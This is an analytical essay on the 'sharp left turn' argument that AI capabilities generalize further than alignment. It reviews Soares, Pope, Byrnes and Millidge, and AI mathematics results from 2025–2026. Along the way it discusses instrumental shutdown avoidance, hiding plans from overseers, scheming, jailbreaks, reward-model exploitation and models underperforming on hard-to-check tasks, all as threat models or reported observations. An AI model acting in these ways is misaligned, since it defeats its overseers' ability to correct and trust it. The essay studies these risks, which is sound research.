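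Yudkowsky's wording avoids the objection, but only by making the premise almost trivial, because he is talking about goals that do well on every training case, and training doesn't penalize those. The important questions are whether many such goals exist and whether a real system is likely to end up with one. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, so that they behave differently on new data. It concludes that standard testing is not enough to assure the safety of widely deployed, generally intelligent systems.

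Soares and the alignment researchers Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman discussed a simple example from medical imaging. Developers want an image classifier to detect collapsed lungs. Many patients in the training images already have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the drain is easier to see than the collapse. A classifier that detects drains instead will score well on those images but miss untreated patients.

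But the classifier's bad method is a failure of capability, which shows that capabilities, like values, can fit the training cases and fail elsewhere. The difference on which the argument depends appears only after training. An agent that relies on a bad method has a reason to fix it, because its plans fail by its own standards. If an agent has an unintended goal, however, its plans can still succeed by its own standards, which gives it no reason to change the goal. The premise is therefore strongest for systems that keep learning or reasoning after their developers have stopped correcting them.

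Human correction also has weaknesses during training. According to the Goodfire post, a system with exactly the values its developers hoped for might get lower scores than one without them. A system with something like human empathy might waste effort wondering whether it should be doing its ten-millionth calculus problem, or whether its overseers think well of it. A system with a stranger objective that happened to suit long hours of calculus would score slightly better. Similarly, if raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, the system will learn to be agreeable. In such cases the correction works as designed but pushes the system's goals in the wrong direction, even in situations that the training covers.

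OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests whether extra training on suitable documents can make a model better aligned. The documents affected behavior in evaluations similar to that training, but the effect shrank as the evaluations became less similar. On more realistic conversations and agent tasks, a model trained on aligned documents scored about the same as one trained on misaligned documents. OpenAI calls these results early and negative, but still hopes that other versions of the method will generalize better. The results suggest that this kind of correction doesn't generalize far. They don't show that bad values generalize further than good ones, since the influence of the misaligned documents faded too.

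Developers can try to make values generalize further by training on a wider range of decisions. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes including choices such as whether to evade human control and how to run the world if the opportunity came up. It also warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system, which might work out that the training scenarios were false.

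Soares's explanation differs from Hebbar's. He expects many of an advanced system's gains in ability to come from outside the training that also shapes its goals, much as most of what modern humans can do is stored in their culture and textbooks rather than in their genomes. He thinks an intelligent system can build each discovery on the last and become steadily more capable without becoming any better aligned.

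This reply uses human culture to support the sharp left turn, but it also makes the source-neutral defense depend on where a system's abilities come from. If nearly all of them come from training in which people also correct the system's goals, Hebbar's objection still largely holds. If they come from discoveries the system makes on its own, no human correction accompanies those discoveries. Soares says that assuming the first case assumes the problem away, but his only reasons to expect the second are the comparison with humans and the general idea that abilities build on one another.

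### What a free parameter proves

Soares describes the system's goal as "a free parameter" in the structure of good reasoning, meaning that good reasoning works equally well for many different goals. The Goodfire post adds that even careless training tends to teach useful skills. If a team meant to train a model on weather records but loaded Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model would learn less about weather than intended, but it would still know more than before. Even learning to deceive a supervisor can make a system cleverer. But careless training is unlikely to teach a system the values its developers had in mind.

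An AI's goals could turn out to be good even if nothing guarantees it. Suppose a hundred possible goals fit the training cases equally well, and ten of them would be acceptable in a much more capable system. If training picked one at random, the chance of a bad result would be 90 percent. But training doesn't pick at random. Human writing and written specifications may favor the acceptable goals, and raters' mistakes may favor others. Nobody knows the real proportions, and Soares's argument doesn't include an estimate of how many goals are acceptable or how likely training is to find one.

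The Goodfire argument about scores does more to fill this gap. If the intended goal earns slightly less reward than its rivals, training is biased against it, and we should expect at least some mismatch. It is unclear how strong this bias is. Gradient descent makes small changes to an existing network rather than comparing every possible goal and selecting the best-scoring one, so a good disposition acquired early might last even if another would score slightly higher. Developers might use this by shaping a model's values before it knows enough to deceive them.

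The size of the mismatch also matters. An assistant that flatters its users is a bad product, but not yet a catastrophe. The catastrophic conclusion requires a small mismatch to become a large one when a powerful system acts on it. For that step, Soares relies on his separate argument that similar goals diverge when something pursues one of them to an extreme.

Soares considers whether developers might have a large target to aim at. An unnamed participant in another of the imagined conversations suggests that a system needn't share anyone's exact values. It could avoid having large effects and defer to its operators, and, the participant adds, it doesn't take a subtle understanding of ethics to see that humans would object to being killed. Soares agrees that deference is probably much easier to achieve than a full set of human values, but he objects that a target being easy to describe doesn't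 mean anyone knows how to make a system aim at it. He thinks we have basically no idea how to build a highly capable AI that would reliably fill the universe with diamond, even though diamond is only carbon atoms in a particular arrangement. Honesty is much harder to define, because a definition has to specify what counts as manipulation and what a speaker may leave out.

In a third conversation, an imagined Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, points out that in current systems it is hard to separate a model's values from its capabilities and from the way developers trained it. Soares replies that this is little reason to think they will stay connected after a sharp left turn, and he expects that they won't. Neither side has shown much. The connection could break, but that possibility alone is not enough to support Soares's prediction that it will.

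### When a restraint looks like a mistake

The fourth premise explains why a capable system might do more than drift. A switched-off AI can't finish its task, whether that is curing a disease or counting grains of sand. So a system that is trying to finish and understands its situation has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody taught it to. It may also have reasons to gather resources and to hide its plans from anyone who would stop them. Researchers call such reasons instrumental because they concern means to many different ends.

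All this assumes a system that pursues outcomes in the world from the start. A program that translates a sentence and then stops has no further goal to protect, however well it translates. Soares imagines the researcher Eric Drexler proposing that developers divide the work among many specialized AI services of this kind, none of which pursues goals over the future. Soares expects that either the services will lack what matters in general intelligence and accomplish too little, or one of them will have enough of it to bring the problem back.

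Whether or not he is right about what general intelligence requires, developers have good commercial reasons to build systems that pursue outcomes, since customers want agents that can finish long jobs. The Goodfire post also predicts that the problem will get worse as developers rely more on long reinforcement learning tasks that leave the AI free to do unexpected things. The assumption is reasonable for such systems, but the first three premises don't imply it, because a system could have excellent beliefs and methods without wanting anything beyond completing its current answer.

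The premise also assumes that the restraint is separate from the goal. For example, two bank employees might both need a colleague's approval for large transfers. One gets it only out of habit, and as she learns how the bank works, she'll notice ways around a rule that slows her down. The other wants to prevent fraud, and as he learns more, he gets better at seeing when a second opinion is needed. More knowledge weakens the restraint only in the first case. Soares would say that nobody knows how to produce the second kind of AI. That may be true, but it repeats the free parameter argument, which showed that a match isn't guaranteed and gave some reason to expect a mismatch.

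Soares has also argued that advanced reasoning will change a system's goals. By Byrnes's account, Soares told Holden Karnofsky in a 2023 discussion that open-ended discovery requires a system to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider its goals, and that this leads to trouble. Byrnes isn't sure he accepts this argument. He considers this process neither safe by default nor doomed, and would want to know how the particular AI worked before forming a strong opinion.

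### The case for the opposite conclusion

In 2022, Ramana Kumar's *Will Capabilities Generalise More?* summarized some of the arguments over the asymmetry claim. The best-known defense of the opposite claim, Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), begins with an offhand remark in a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, a reward model learns to predict which outputs people will prefer, and the main model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The paper conjectured that the reward model usually generalizes better than the model it trains. Millidge thought that, if so, judging outcomes might be easier than bringing them about, and alignment might extend further than capabilities.

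He gives five reasons. The first is that reward models take little work to build. Developers often add a small network, or even a single layer, to a large language model, and the result works well. Language models also seem to judge whether a situation is ethical about as well as people do. This is good evidence that a capable model already contains much of the information needed to recognize what people want.

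Millidge also points out that judging outcomes leaves more room for caution than bringing them about. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome would be good can assume it would be bad and avoid it, but to bring about an outcome, it has to hit a precise target despite incomplete knowledge. Caution still requires the AI to recognize when it is uncertain. Armstrong's team worked on a small version of this problem, in which a classifier is trained only on smiling faces labeled as happy and sad faces labeled as sad, with matching words printed on them. Given a smiling face with the word "sad" on it, the classifier should recognize that its training supports two interpretations and ask a person which one is correct. Soares considers such requests for clarification worth having, but he doesn't think they explain how to make a highly capable system care about the answer.

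A third reason comes from the theory of computation, where checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Millidge thinks something similar holds in ordinary life, because people can usually tell whether a hypothetical situation would be good long before they could bring it about. The comparison works best when someone has described the situation fully. A person asked to approve a thousand-page plan for reorganizing a country's power grid has to work out what the plan would do before judging it, which can be nearly as hard as writing the plan.

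His last two reasons concern people. He argues that most human problems come from not knowing what we want or not being able to get it, and that very few come from mistaking bad situations for good ones. Children know what they want, even in situations that are new to them, years before they can do much about it. These examples show that a mind can apply its own values to unfamiliar cases. But a child who knows what she wants may want something quite different from what her parents want for her. Developers need an AI's values to match someone else's, and the observation about children doesn't settle whether they will.

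The strongest point on this side is that people's preferences already extend beyond their abilities. Summarizing Millidge and Pope, Byrnes notes that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is certainly against making one. If developers can give an AI this preference, the preference will also apply to methods that no human has thought of. Once the AI has learned enough to recognize such a method, it won't need a new value to reject it. When it isn't sure what people would want, it can also ask them or hold back.

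Comments under Byrnes's review strengthen the case. One commenter points out that developers can describe what they want in far more detail than a few crude drives for food and comfort could. Language models train on millions of personal stories and other people's reactions to them, court decisions, and thousands of philosophy books. Another commenter argues that concepts generalize further than sensations do. An animal that likes a sweet taste will like it even in foods that are bad for it, whereas a person committed to fairness can apply that idea to an institution that didn't exist when they learned the word. If an AI's goals consist of such concepts, they should be easier to apply to new situations.

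### Understanding a preference and acting on it

Defenders answer that an AI can know what people want without wanting it too. Soares never expected OpenMind's system to forget its ethics, and the Goodfire post likewise denies that the main obstacle is an AI that misunderstands its supervisors. A con man may understand his victim's hopes better than the victim's friends do, and use that understanding to deceive him. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, show that knowing what people want can partly separate from acting on it in current systems. A model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests keeps its knowledge and skills, and very likely still knows that its developers would object.

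Millidge's thesis bears on an AI's goals as well as its knowledge, because he also describes how the two can be connected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model's scores shape what the main model does. In an AI that makes explicit plans, developers could use such scores directly as the standard for choosing among plans. Millidge calls it trivial to get an agent of that kind to plan for a specified value. If the AI understood human preferences well, developers could then connect that understanding to its decisions. Pope makes a related point about ordinary training. He argues that its main effect is to make a system that was trained to act a certain way in one situation more likely to do similar things in similar situations. On this view, training that rewards kind behavior mostly produces kind behavior, and anyone who predicts a different result has to explain why.

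Defenders therefore can't treat the gap between knowing and wanting as unbridgeable, since developers partly bridge it every day. But this doesn't settle the matter, because Pope's "similar situations" are ones where nobody expects a sharp left turn. Millidge also admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instill values in a system that combines explicit planning with learned habits, as he thinks people do. He warns that a model may find and exploit errors in its reward model, especially if the reward model is much weaker than the model itself, as is typical in current systems.

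Millidge's thesis is therefore best supported as a claim about judgment. A system that can do new things will usually be able to tell whether people would approve of them. Whether it will do what people approve of depends on how developers connect its judgment to its actions, and neither the source-neutral defense nor Millidge's essay shows whether that connection will hold.

Even with a perfect connection, an AI could help people do dangerous things. Byrnes points out that governments allow, and often fund, research on dangerous viruses, though he considers the risk of a laboratory escape wildly out of proportion to the benefits. Almost everyone opposes a plague, but an AI that faithfully did what these institutions asked would help with research that could start one. To do better, it would have to question the preferences of the people it serves, and then the argument that it can safely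 rely on those preferences would no longer apply.

### Are more capable models easier to align?

Some critics think experience already counts against the asymmetry claim. Pope listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and expected no serious interference in any of the 88 combinations. He therefore expected the techniques to survive a fast takeoff driven by AI research. But the advances he listed are fairly modest, and defenders of the claim are worried about much larger ones.

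In the discussion under his response to Pope, Mowshowitz took the opposing view, saying he expects sufficiently large advances in capabilities to "inherently break our desired alignment properties under all known techniques". A commenter replied that nearly all the empirical evidence they had seen contradicted this. In their experience, more capable systems are easier to work with in almost every way, and techniques developed for weaker models usually work even better on stronger ones.

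Another commenter said this would presumably stop being true if a system were scheming against its developers, and asked whether the critic meant that present evidence made such scheming very unlikely. The commenter also gave over-optimization of a reward model as an example that requires no scheming. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a stronger system is better at finding answers that score well because of the reward model's mistakes.

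A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad but gets the highest possible score by mistake, and no good answer scores as high. A system generates *n* answers at random and submits the one with the highest score. The probability that it submits a bad answer is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This probability is about 0.5 percent with 5 attempts and about 99 percent with 5,000. The reward model is no worse, but the system now searches widely enough to find its errors. Real systems don't generate answers independently at random, but the danger is similar. A Redwood Research post written with Westover and Khandelwal argues more generally that reinforcement learning eventually finds the weaknesses in any fixed reward model, so there is a limit to what selection against one such model can achieve.

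The commenter who raised over-optimization also limited the objection. If developers stop training at the right moment for each model, more capable models probably do better on most tasks, but training every model for the same length of time eventually gives worse results. This partly reconciles the two sides, since techniques can keep working if people adjust them as models improve. To adjust them, people have to notice when higher scores no longer mean better behavior.

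For now, people can often check what models are doing. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, people could still understand the behavior of the models of the time by reviewing it directly, though another model's help was sometimes useful with long records. The paper describes the hard problem as making sure that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check. Success with models that people can check is weak evidence about models that they can't. Mowshowitz's claim goes too far in the other direction, because the four premises give reasons to worry about known techniques but don't show that all of them must fail.

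"Easier to work with" is also an ambiguous measure. A more capable model understands vague instructions better and makes fewer mistakes, so it will seem more cooperative even if its goals are no closer to its developers' goals. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) questions whether recent models even seem cooperative. It reports that they barely seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check, mainly conceptual work and writing, and that Anthropic's recent models Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 often seem much less aligned in practice than Anthropic's descriptions would suggest. This is one person's experience, and poor effort on an essay is very different from resisting shutdown. But the failures are most obvious where human correction is weakest, as we would expect from the second premise.

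## Systems that keep learning without new human input

Soares expects much of an advanced AI's ability to come from discoveries it makes by itself, while nobody is correcting its goals. He gives little detail about how an AI would make them. Steven Byrnes gives more in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, his January 2025 review of the debate. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to support detailed predictions about AI. But he still expects a sharp left turn, because he thinks AI systems will eventually learn the way human civilization does, without anyone giving them new material.

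Suppose we lock a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with paper and pens. They receive no new data, but they come out knowing more mathematics, and another month would add more. AlphaZero also kept improving with more training, but in chess it had a simulator that always correctly determined who had won. The mathematicians have only their sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. Byrnes calls this "discernment" and thinks people can apply it to any subject.

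### Three ingredients of open-ended progress

Byrnes thinks progress of this kind needs three ingredients:

- Generation: something produces new ideas and passes them around.
- Selection: something keeps the ideas that work and drops the others.
- Accumulation: new ideas build on the ones that survived, with no fixed end point.

Evolution and science both involve generating variety, selecting from it, and building on what was selected. In evolution, mutations produce variety, some variants leave more offspring, and later mutations modify the survivors. In science, researchers propose theories, reject the ones that fail, and teach the rest to students, who start from there.

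Byrnes argues that Pope's account of culture covers only generation. Pope explains that humans transmit far more information to each other than other animals do. Language models resemble humans in this respect, so Pope sees no reason to expect a sharp break in their abilities. According to Byrnes, an AI with generation alone can keep up with human knowledge and even add a little to it if a person picks out its good ideas. Without that person, nonsense accumulates, like the misleading AI-generated pictures that turn up in image searches. An AI with all three ingredients could go as far beyond present knowledge as we have gone beyond that of ancient Egypt.

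The charge is only partly fair. Pope does account for accumulation, since his explanation depends on each generation adding to what it received, but he says little about selection. He assumes in his calculation that one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the permanent stock of culture, and the result is the same whichever part it is. A culture that kept a random ten-thousandth of its members' thoughts would accumulate superstitions and mistakes as quickly as knowledge. Something has to separate the knowledge from the rest, and anyone forecasting AI progress has to consider whether AI systems can do that.

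### The story of Ev

Byrnes replaces the evolution analogy with a thought experiment in which a designer called Ev built the human brain and body 100,000 years ago. Ev is very clever but can't foresee everything. She wants each person to pass on their genes about as well as they can, given what everyone else is doing. She writes a learning algorithm for the brain and adds innate drives to steer it, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. Then she tests groups of these humans in Africa, adjusts the design until they do well, and leaves.

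When she comes back in 2025, people have the same drives but lead lives she would never have predicted. Some care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky. Some dislike the hunger she gave them and take Ozempic to reduce it. She gave them a drive to explore so that they would learn their surroundings, and they satisfy it by wandering through video games at home. Hardly anyone wants to pass on their genes for its own sake, since people who did would bid their life savings to be a sperm donor.

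The same drives now lead to different behavior because people face different choices. Ev had tested the taste for sweetness in a place without ice cream. In most species, a distribution shift comes from outside, such as a cooling climate or a new predator. Occasionally a species causes one itself, as when burrowing animals slowly change the soil they live in. Humans caused theirs much faster, by inventing things. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift.

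This limits what developers can learn from testing. They can put an AI into thousands of simulated situations before releasing it, but they have to think of those situations first. To be much use, an AI that runs a company has to keep finding options that nobody listed in advance. Its methods of reasoning should still work on the new options, because the same habits of experiment and logic that worked for 17th-century physicists work for biotechnologists today. It is uncertain whether its goals will still lead to behavior the developers like, for the reasons behind the asymmetry claim.

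The story supports the claim that developers will be surprised more strongly than the claim that the surprise will be a disaster. Byrnes makes this point by asking how Ev would feel if people replaced their DNA with a cancer-proof substitute. She might be pleased if she wanted genes to spread in any chemical form, or horrified if she cared about DNA in particular. Both aims would have led her to build the same humans, so we can't tell from the story which she had.

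Ev is a better match for AI developers than natural selection. Like them, she designs a learner and its rewards, and a human's lifetime of learning corresponds to the training of an AI. This answers Pope's objection that the human case involved two very different processes, one billions of times faster than the other. But his point about separate training runs still applies, since no individual grew up on Ev's savanna and then moved to a city full of ice cream. One AI that runs for three years is more like one adult than like 5,000 generations of people, and adults often keep their values through major technological change. Byrnes replies that adults never stop learning either, and that he means the way a person's goals change over decades. His analogy therefore fits best if an AI keeps learning for a long time, or if AIs train their own successors.

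Ev also left her creations alone for 100,000 years, which no developer needs to do, and Byrnes considers this difference important. In early 2025 people took part in nearly every step of AI systems' work, so whenever a discovery opened up new options, a person could say which were acceptable. He doubts that this will last, because people are in the loop partly to supply the selection and accumulation that the systems lack. Once an AI can supply its own, keeping people involved adds expense and delay. He sees one way to avoid having to predict the outcome, which is to give AIs social and moral drives that we approve of and then accept whatever they come to want, as we do with the next generation of humans. He doesn't think current training would produce such drives, and he leans pessimistic overall. He does not seem to have become more hopeful since, judging by the titles of two later posts,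 *Foom & Doom 2: Technical alignment is hard* (June 2025) and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence.

### One jump or continuing growth?

The objection from culture treats the human jump as a one-time event, the move from having no science to having some. Byrnes replies that people are still generating, selecting and accumulating ideas, so he is confident that Ev would be even more shocked if she went away for another 100,000 years and came back.

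This answer describes steady growth, which does not by itself contradict the one-time-harvest argument's conclusion that AI has no second jump ahead of it. But it exposes a weakness in the argument's first two premises. The first is that humans pulled ahead when they *started accumulating* knowledge. The second is that pretraining gives a language model the knowledge they had accumulated. A student who inherits a library has the results of centuries of research, but may still be unable to do any. If a language model is in that position, it has the knowledge that humans accumulated but has yet to start the process that caused their jump.

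Byrnes also has a reason to think that a system could learn more from the library itself. He says the data he needs for his own neuroscience research often already exists, somewhere among hundreds of thousands of published papers that nobody has analyzed well.

Byrnes has a good answer about reach but says less about suddenness. Human culture accumulated slowly for most of the 100,000 years, and Ev finds the change abrupt because she wasn't there to watch it. A developer who checks on a system every week might see only steady improvement. Byrnes thinks autonomous learning could start with one new training run using a better algorithm, but he thinks a more gradual transition is likelier, perhaps over a couple of years. He expects developers to waste that time. In replies to readers, he uses "sharp left turn" to mean only this transition and leaves open what will happen to the system's values.

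One of those readers expected gradual progress for a different reason. The reader cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for pretraining rises as the 20th power of the desired accuracy, so doubling accuracy would take about a million times as much (2²⁰). The reader argued that each new model would therefore be only slightly better than the last. Byrnes replied that autonomous learning doesn't depend on making models bigger. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons over 100,000 years with basically the same brains, and nobody from outside gave them larger ones or new training data. Language models, by contrast, had improved over the previous six months because humans changed them. Byrnes also distinguishes autonomous learning from AI research done by AIs, which would correspond to early humans breeding cleverer descendants.

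Pope doesn't rule out a transition like this. When a reader of his essay suggested that better algorithms or autonomous learning might give one training run important new abilities, he replied that sudden jumps from such sources were more likely than a repeat of the human jump.

### Pope's loop

In a comment under Mowshowitz's response, Pope described his own procedure by which an AI could improve without new human data. It needs a model to generate outputs and a classifier, which is anything that can tell better outputs from worse ones. The classifier could be another neural network, a person, or a program that runs the model's code and scores the result.

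1. Train the model on some initial data, so that its outputs are roughly as good as that data.
2. Sample many outputs from the model.
3. Keep the ones that the classifier scores highest.
4. Train a new model on those.
5. Repeat until higher scores no longer mean better outputs.

If the classifier is a version of the model, the developer can also build a new classifier from each new model, and the two may improve together.

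Some invented numbers show how powerful the loop can be. Suppose 1 percent of a model's outputs are good, and the classifier keeps 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad. Each round then multiplies the ratio of good outputs to bad by nine. If every new model reproduces the mixture it was trained on, the share of good outputs rises to about 8 percent after one round, 45 percent after two and 88 percent after three. (This only changes the proportions. To go beyond its starting data, a new model must sometimes produce something better than any of its examples.)

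The same arithmetic shows how a classifier's errors, like a reward model's, build up over the rounds. Suppose a few bad outputs have a quality that fools the classifier, so that it keeps 95 percent of them. At first there is only one for every thousand good outputs, so nobody notices. But their ratio to the good ones grows by about 5.6 percent a round, and after 128 rounds the bad outputs outnumber the good. In his reply to Pope, Mowshowitz warned that each model would inherit the classifier's flaws, that later rounds would probably amplify them, and that alignment would have to survive every round too.

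How far the loop can improve a system depends on the field. In chess, the rules act as a classifier that is always right about who won. A weak player can still look strong by beating an even weaker one, so developers test each version against many opponents, mostly its own past versions. With that precaution, the system can keep improving until it surpasses the best human players.

Formal proof is nearly as favorable. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step of an argument. A developer can sample a thousand attempted proofs from a model and train it on the three that pass. This process stalls only if a problem is so hard that no attempt passes, which leaves nothing to train on. Lean also can't check whether a theorem was worth proving.

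Military strategy is much harder to learn this way. We could ask a model for a thousand plans and have retired generals or a computerized war game choose the best. The first few rounds would probably remove the foolish plans. After that, the model would learn what impresses generals, or which supply problems the war game leaves out. Real wars would be a better test, but we can't fight enough of them to collect training data. Pope thinks most important fields have the same problem.

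### Judgment that improves by itself

Byrnes accepts that the loop is part of the explanation, but he thinks Pope overlooks that human judgment can improve without a reliable outside check. People who spend years on mathematics get better at telling which ideas are plausible and important, and they built the subject before proof assistants such as Lean existed. Byrnes's example is Alexander Grothendieck, who felt slow and clumsy beside colleagues who picked up new ideas easily. His sense of which concepts were right was so good that he rebuilt the foundations of a large part of mathematics.

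Pope's procedure allows for this, since the classifier can improve along with the model. But Pope expects a classifier without an outside check to drift away from the truth in most fields as the rounds go on, while Byrnes thinks the human record shows that it doesn't have to.

Mathematics is a favorable example for Byrnes, however. Mathematicians had no Lean, but they had written proofs that others could check line by line, and they could tell from a contradiction that something had gone wrong. Byrnes imagines a cynic who says that the fields without such checks, moral philosophy, economics and military strategy, have made no real progress in 50 years. He thinks this is far too strong but contains some truth. One reason he suggests is that people with good judgment in science can gather evidence until the others have to give in, whereas in philosophy they can't, so those with bad ideas keep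 their jobs and hire people who agree with them.

Byrnes also objects to how Pope treats experiments in his second route to a fast takeoff, through new data. Byrnes reads Pope as implying that we could measure how far an AI has gone beyond human knowledge by counting its new datasets and training runs. He considers that nonsense, because some scientists have always achieved far more than others with the same amount of measurement. Deciding which experiments are worth running and what their results mean takes judgment. An AI with excellent judgment might therefore need few experiments, and developers who tracked only those experiments would underestimate it.

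### What AI systems had discovered by late 2026

Byrnes claimed in January 2025 that publicly available models did not have all three ingredients to any significant degree. A language model could notice a mistake during a conversation, but its network stayed the same, so the correction was lost when the conversation ended. A scientist who finds a mistake can correct her beliefs, and the next edition of the textbook leaves the mistake out. Byrnes also wrote that no AI had autonomously proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture, though he joked that this might have changed in the past few hours.

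That last remark is now out of date. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs, among a given number of points in the plane, that can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the model found an infinite family of better ones. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics, and says outside mathematicians checked the proof.

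A more controlled test came in September with Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved Erdős problems that he considered both important and difficult. The selection matters because many of the hundreds of problems Erdős left had attracted little attention and turned out to be easy. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that passed a Lean check. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. Four other models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, but the whole effort cost over $220,000, and another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed.

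No one had published a solution to any of these problems, so the models could not have memorized one. The models also had no internet access, only an offline library of mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The five solutions are clear examples of AI discovering something that was not in the human record. They also show that such discoveries were still uncommon in September.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts under the heading *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they claim progress on 372 open problems. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that an unreleased model tried about 4,000 problems, in most cases with a single prompt, and that each result took about three hours of computing on average. One manuscript claims to prove a weaker form of the Riemann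 hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said it would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, that result was an exception to the usual procedure, and people edited the text to make it easier to read.

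Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems by October 29, many of them through OpenAI's release. The rise from two to 17 makes one version of the harvest argument hard to defend, although it doesn't measure one model's progress under fixed conditions. According to the forum post on a culture overhang, progress would slow after the easy discoveries, but in mathematics AI has moved on to problems that an expert had chosen for their difficulty.

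### Which ingredients do these results show?

They clearly show generation. They also show selection, some of it without an automatic check. The unit distance proof was 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. A later project's Lean translation ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on. The model is therefore very unlikely to have found its argument by having Lean check each attempt. In July 2025, six months after Byrnes's review, another OpenAI model had already reached a gold-medal score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It wrote its proofs in plain language without tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* (2025), and former medalists had to grade them.

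The October release gives some idea of how reliable this judgment is. About 42 percent of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof. Mowshowitz argues that the model's own checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found more. He adds that a large part of the model's recorded reasoning goes into verification. This checking is the kind of discernment Byrnes described, though people still have to find where it failed.

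There is much less evidence of accumulation. Epoch AI gave its agents a memory that lasts throughout an attempt, so they could build on their own partial results for up to 72 hours. Some of OpenAI's manuscripts also build on others. The company withdrew three within a day because a sign error in one had invalidated a construction that the other two used. Errors can spread this way when a system builds on work that nobody has checked. But none of this shows that a model became a better mathematician by solving problems. The solutions will probably enter the training data of later models, as Epoch AI expects, and those models may then improve. In that case developers are completing Pope's loop by deciding what to train on and when.

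People may also have chosen most of the questions. OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because those problems were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model has begun to show some of the sense for which questions are worth asking that Byrnes admires in Grothendieck.

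### Fields without an automatic check

Mathematics is where Pope's loop should work best, so he would also predict success there. The results count against the idea that AI must slow down at the edge of human knowledge. They don't settle the dispute between Pope and Byrnes, because the two disagree about fields where nothing can reliably score an answer, and none of these discoveries comes from such a field. The economist Kevin Bryan responded to the October release by urging AI companies to do the same for medicine and batteries as fast as possible. Those fields need experiments, so an AI could not have confirmed a new cancer drug by thinking for three hours.

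The proofs in ordinary prose are the best evidence for Byrnes, because the models judged long arguments without a computer to check them. Some of that ability might carry over to law or economics, though mathematical proofs are unusual in that a careful reader can find the exact line where one fails. A business plan can be sensible at every step and still fail because customers don't want the product. The models may also have learned to judge arguments by training on problems with known answers. Byrnes supposed that developers had trained earlier reasoning models this way, and he had heard that those models got better at new problems in science and mathematics but slightly worse at poetry.

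No program can score whether a reader can follow the manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague looked up one of his favorite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, although another mathematician thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. So a model can solve a problem that defeated experts and then fail to explain the solution to them. We would expect this if the model's judgment is much better where training could check the answer, but it could also mean only that OpenAI made little effort to train it to write clearly.

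Even a Lean proof leaves some things for people to judge. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for moving fluids, and supplied a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean code didn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. On October 26 the company claimed three more results, including one about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It has withheld that 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The members say they want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

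Byrnes's description of early 2025 therefore needs revising for mathematics, where some models can now generate new ideas and select good ones well enough to solve important open problems. It still holds for accumulation, as far as the published results show. Researchers could test this directly by repeating his thought experiment with AI systems in place of the mathematicians. They would leave a group of systems alone for a month, with no new data or human help, and compare what the systems can solve before and after. To distinguish Byrnes's view from Pope's, they would need a subject without a proof checker and people able to judge the answers.

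## Whether the source of a capability gain affects values

A language model can become more capable because it was trained on more human text, because it was trained on problems with known answers, or because other AI systems found a better way to train it. According to the source-neutral defense, every route is equally dangerous.

This premise may mean that no source of capability guarantees good values, which is true but weak, since a source can make good values likely without guaranteeing them. It may also mean that good values are equally unlikely whatever the source. Defenders of the argument need something close to this second claim, because if capability from some sources tends to come with the intended values, developers could rely on those sources.

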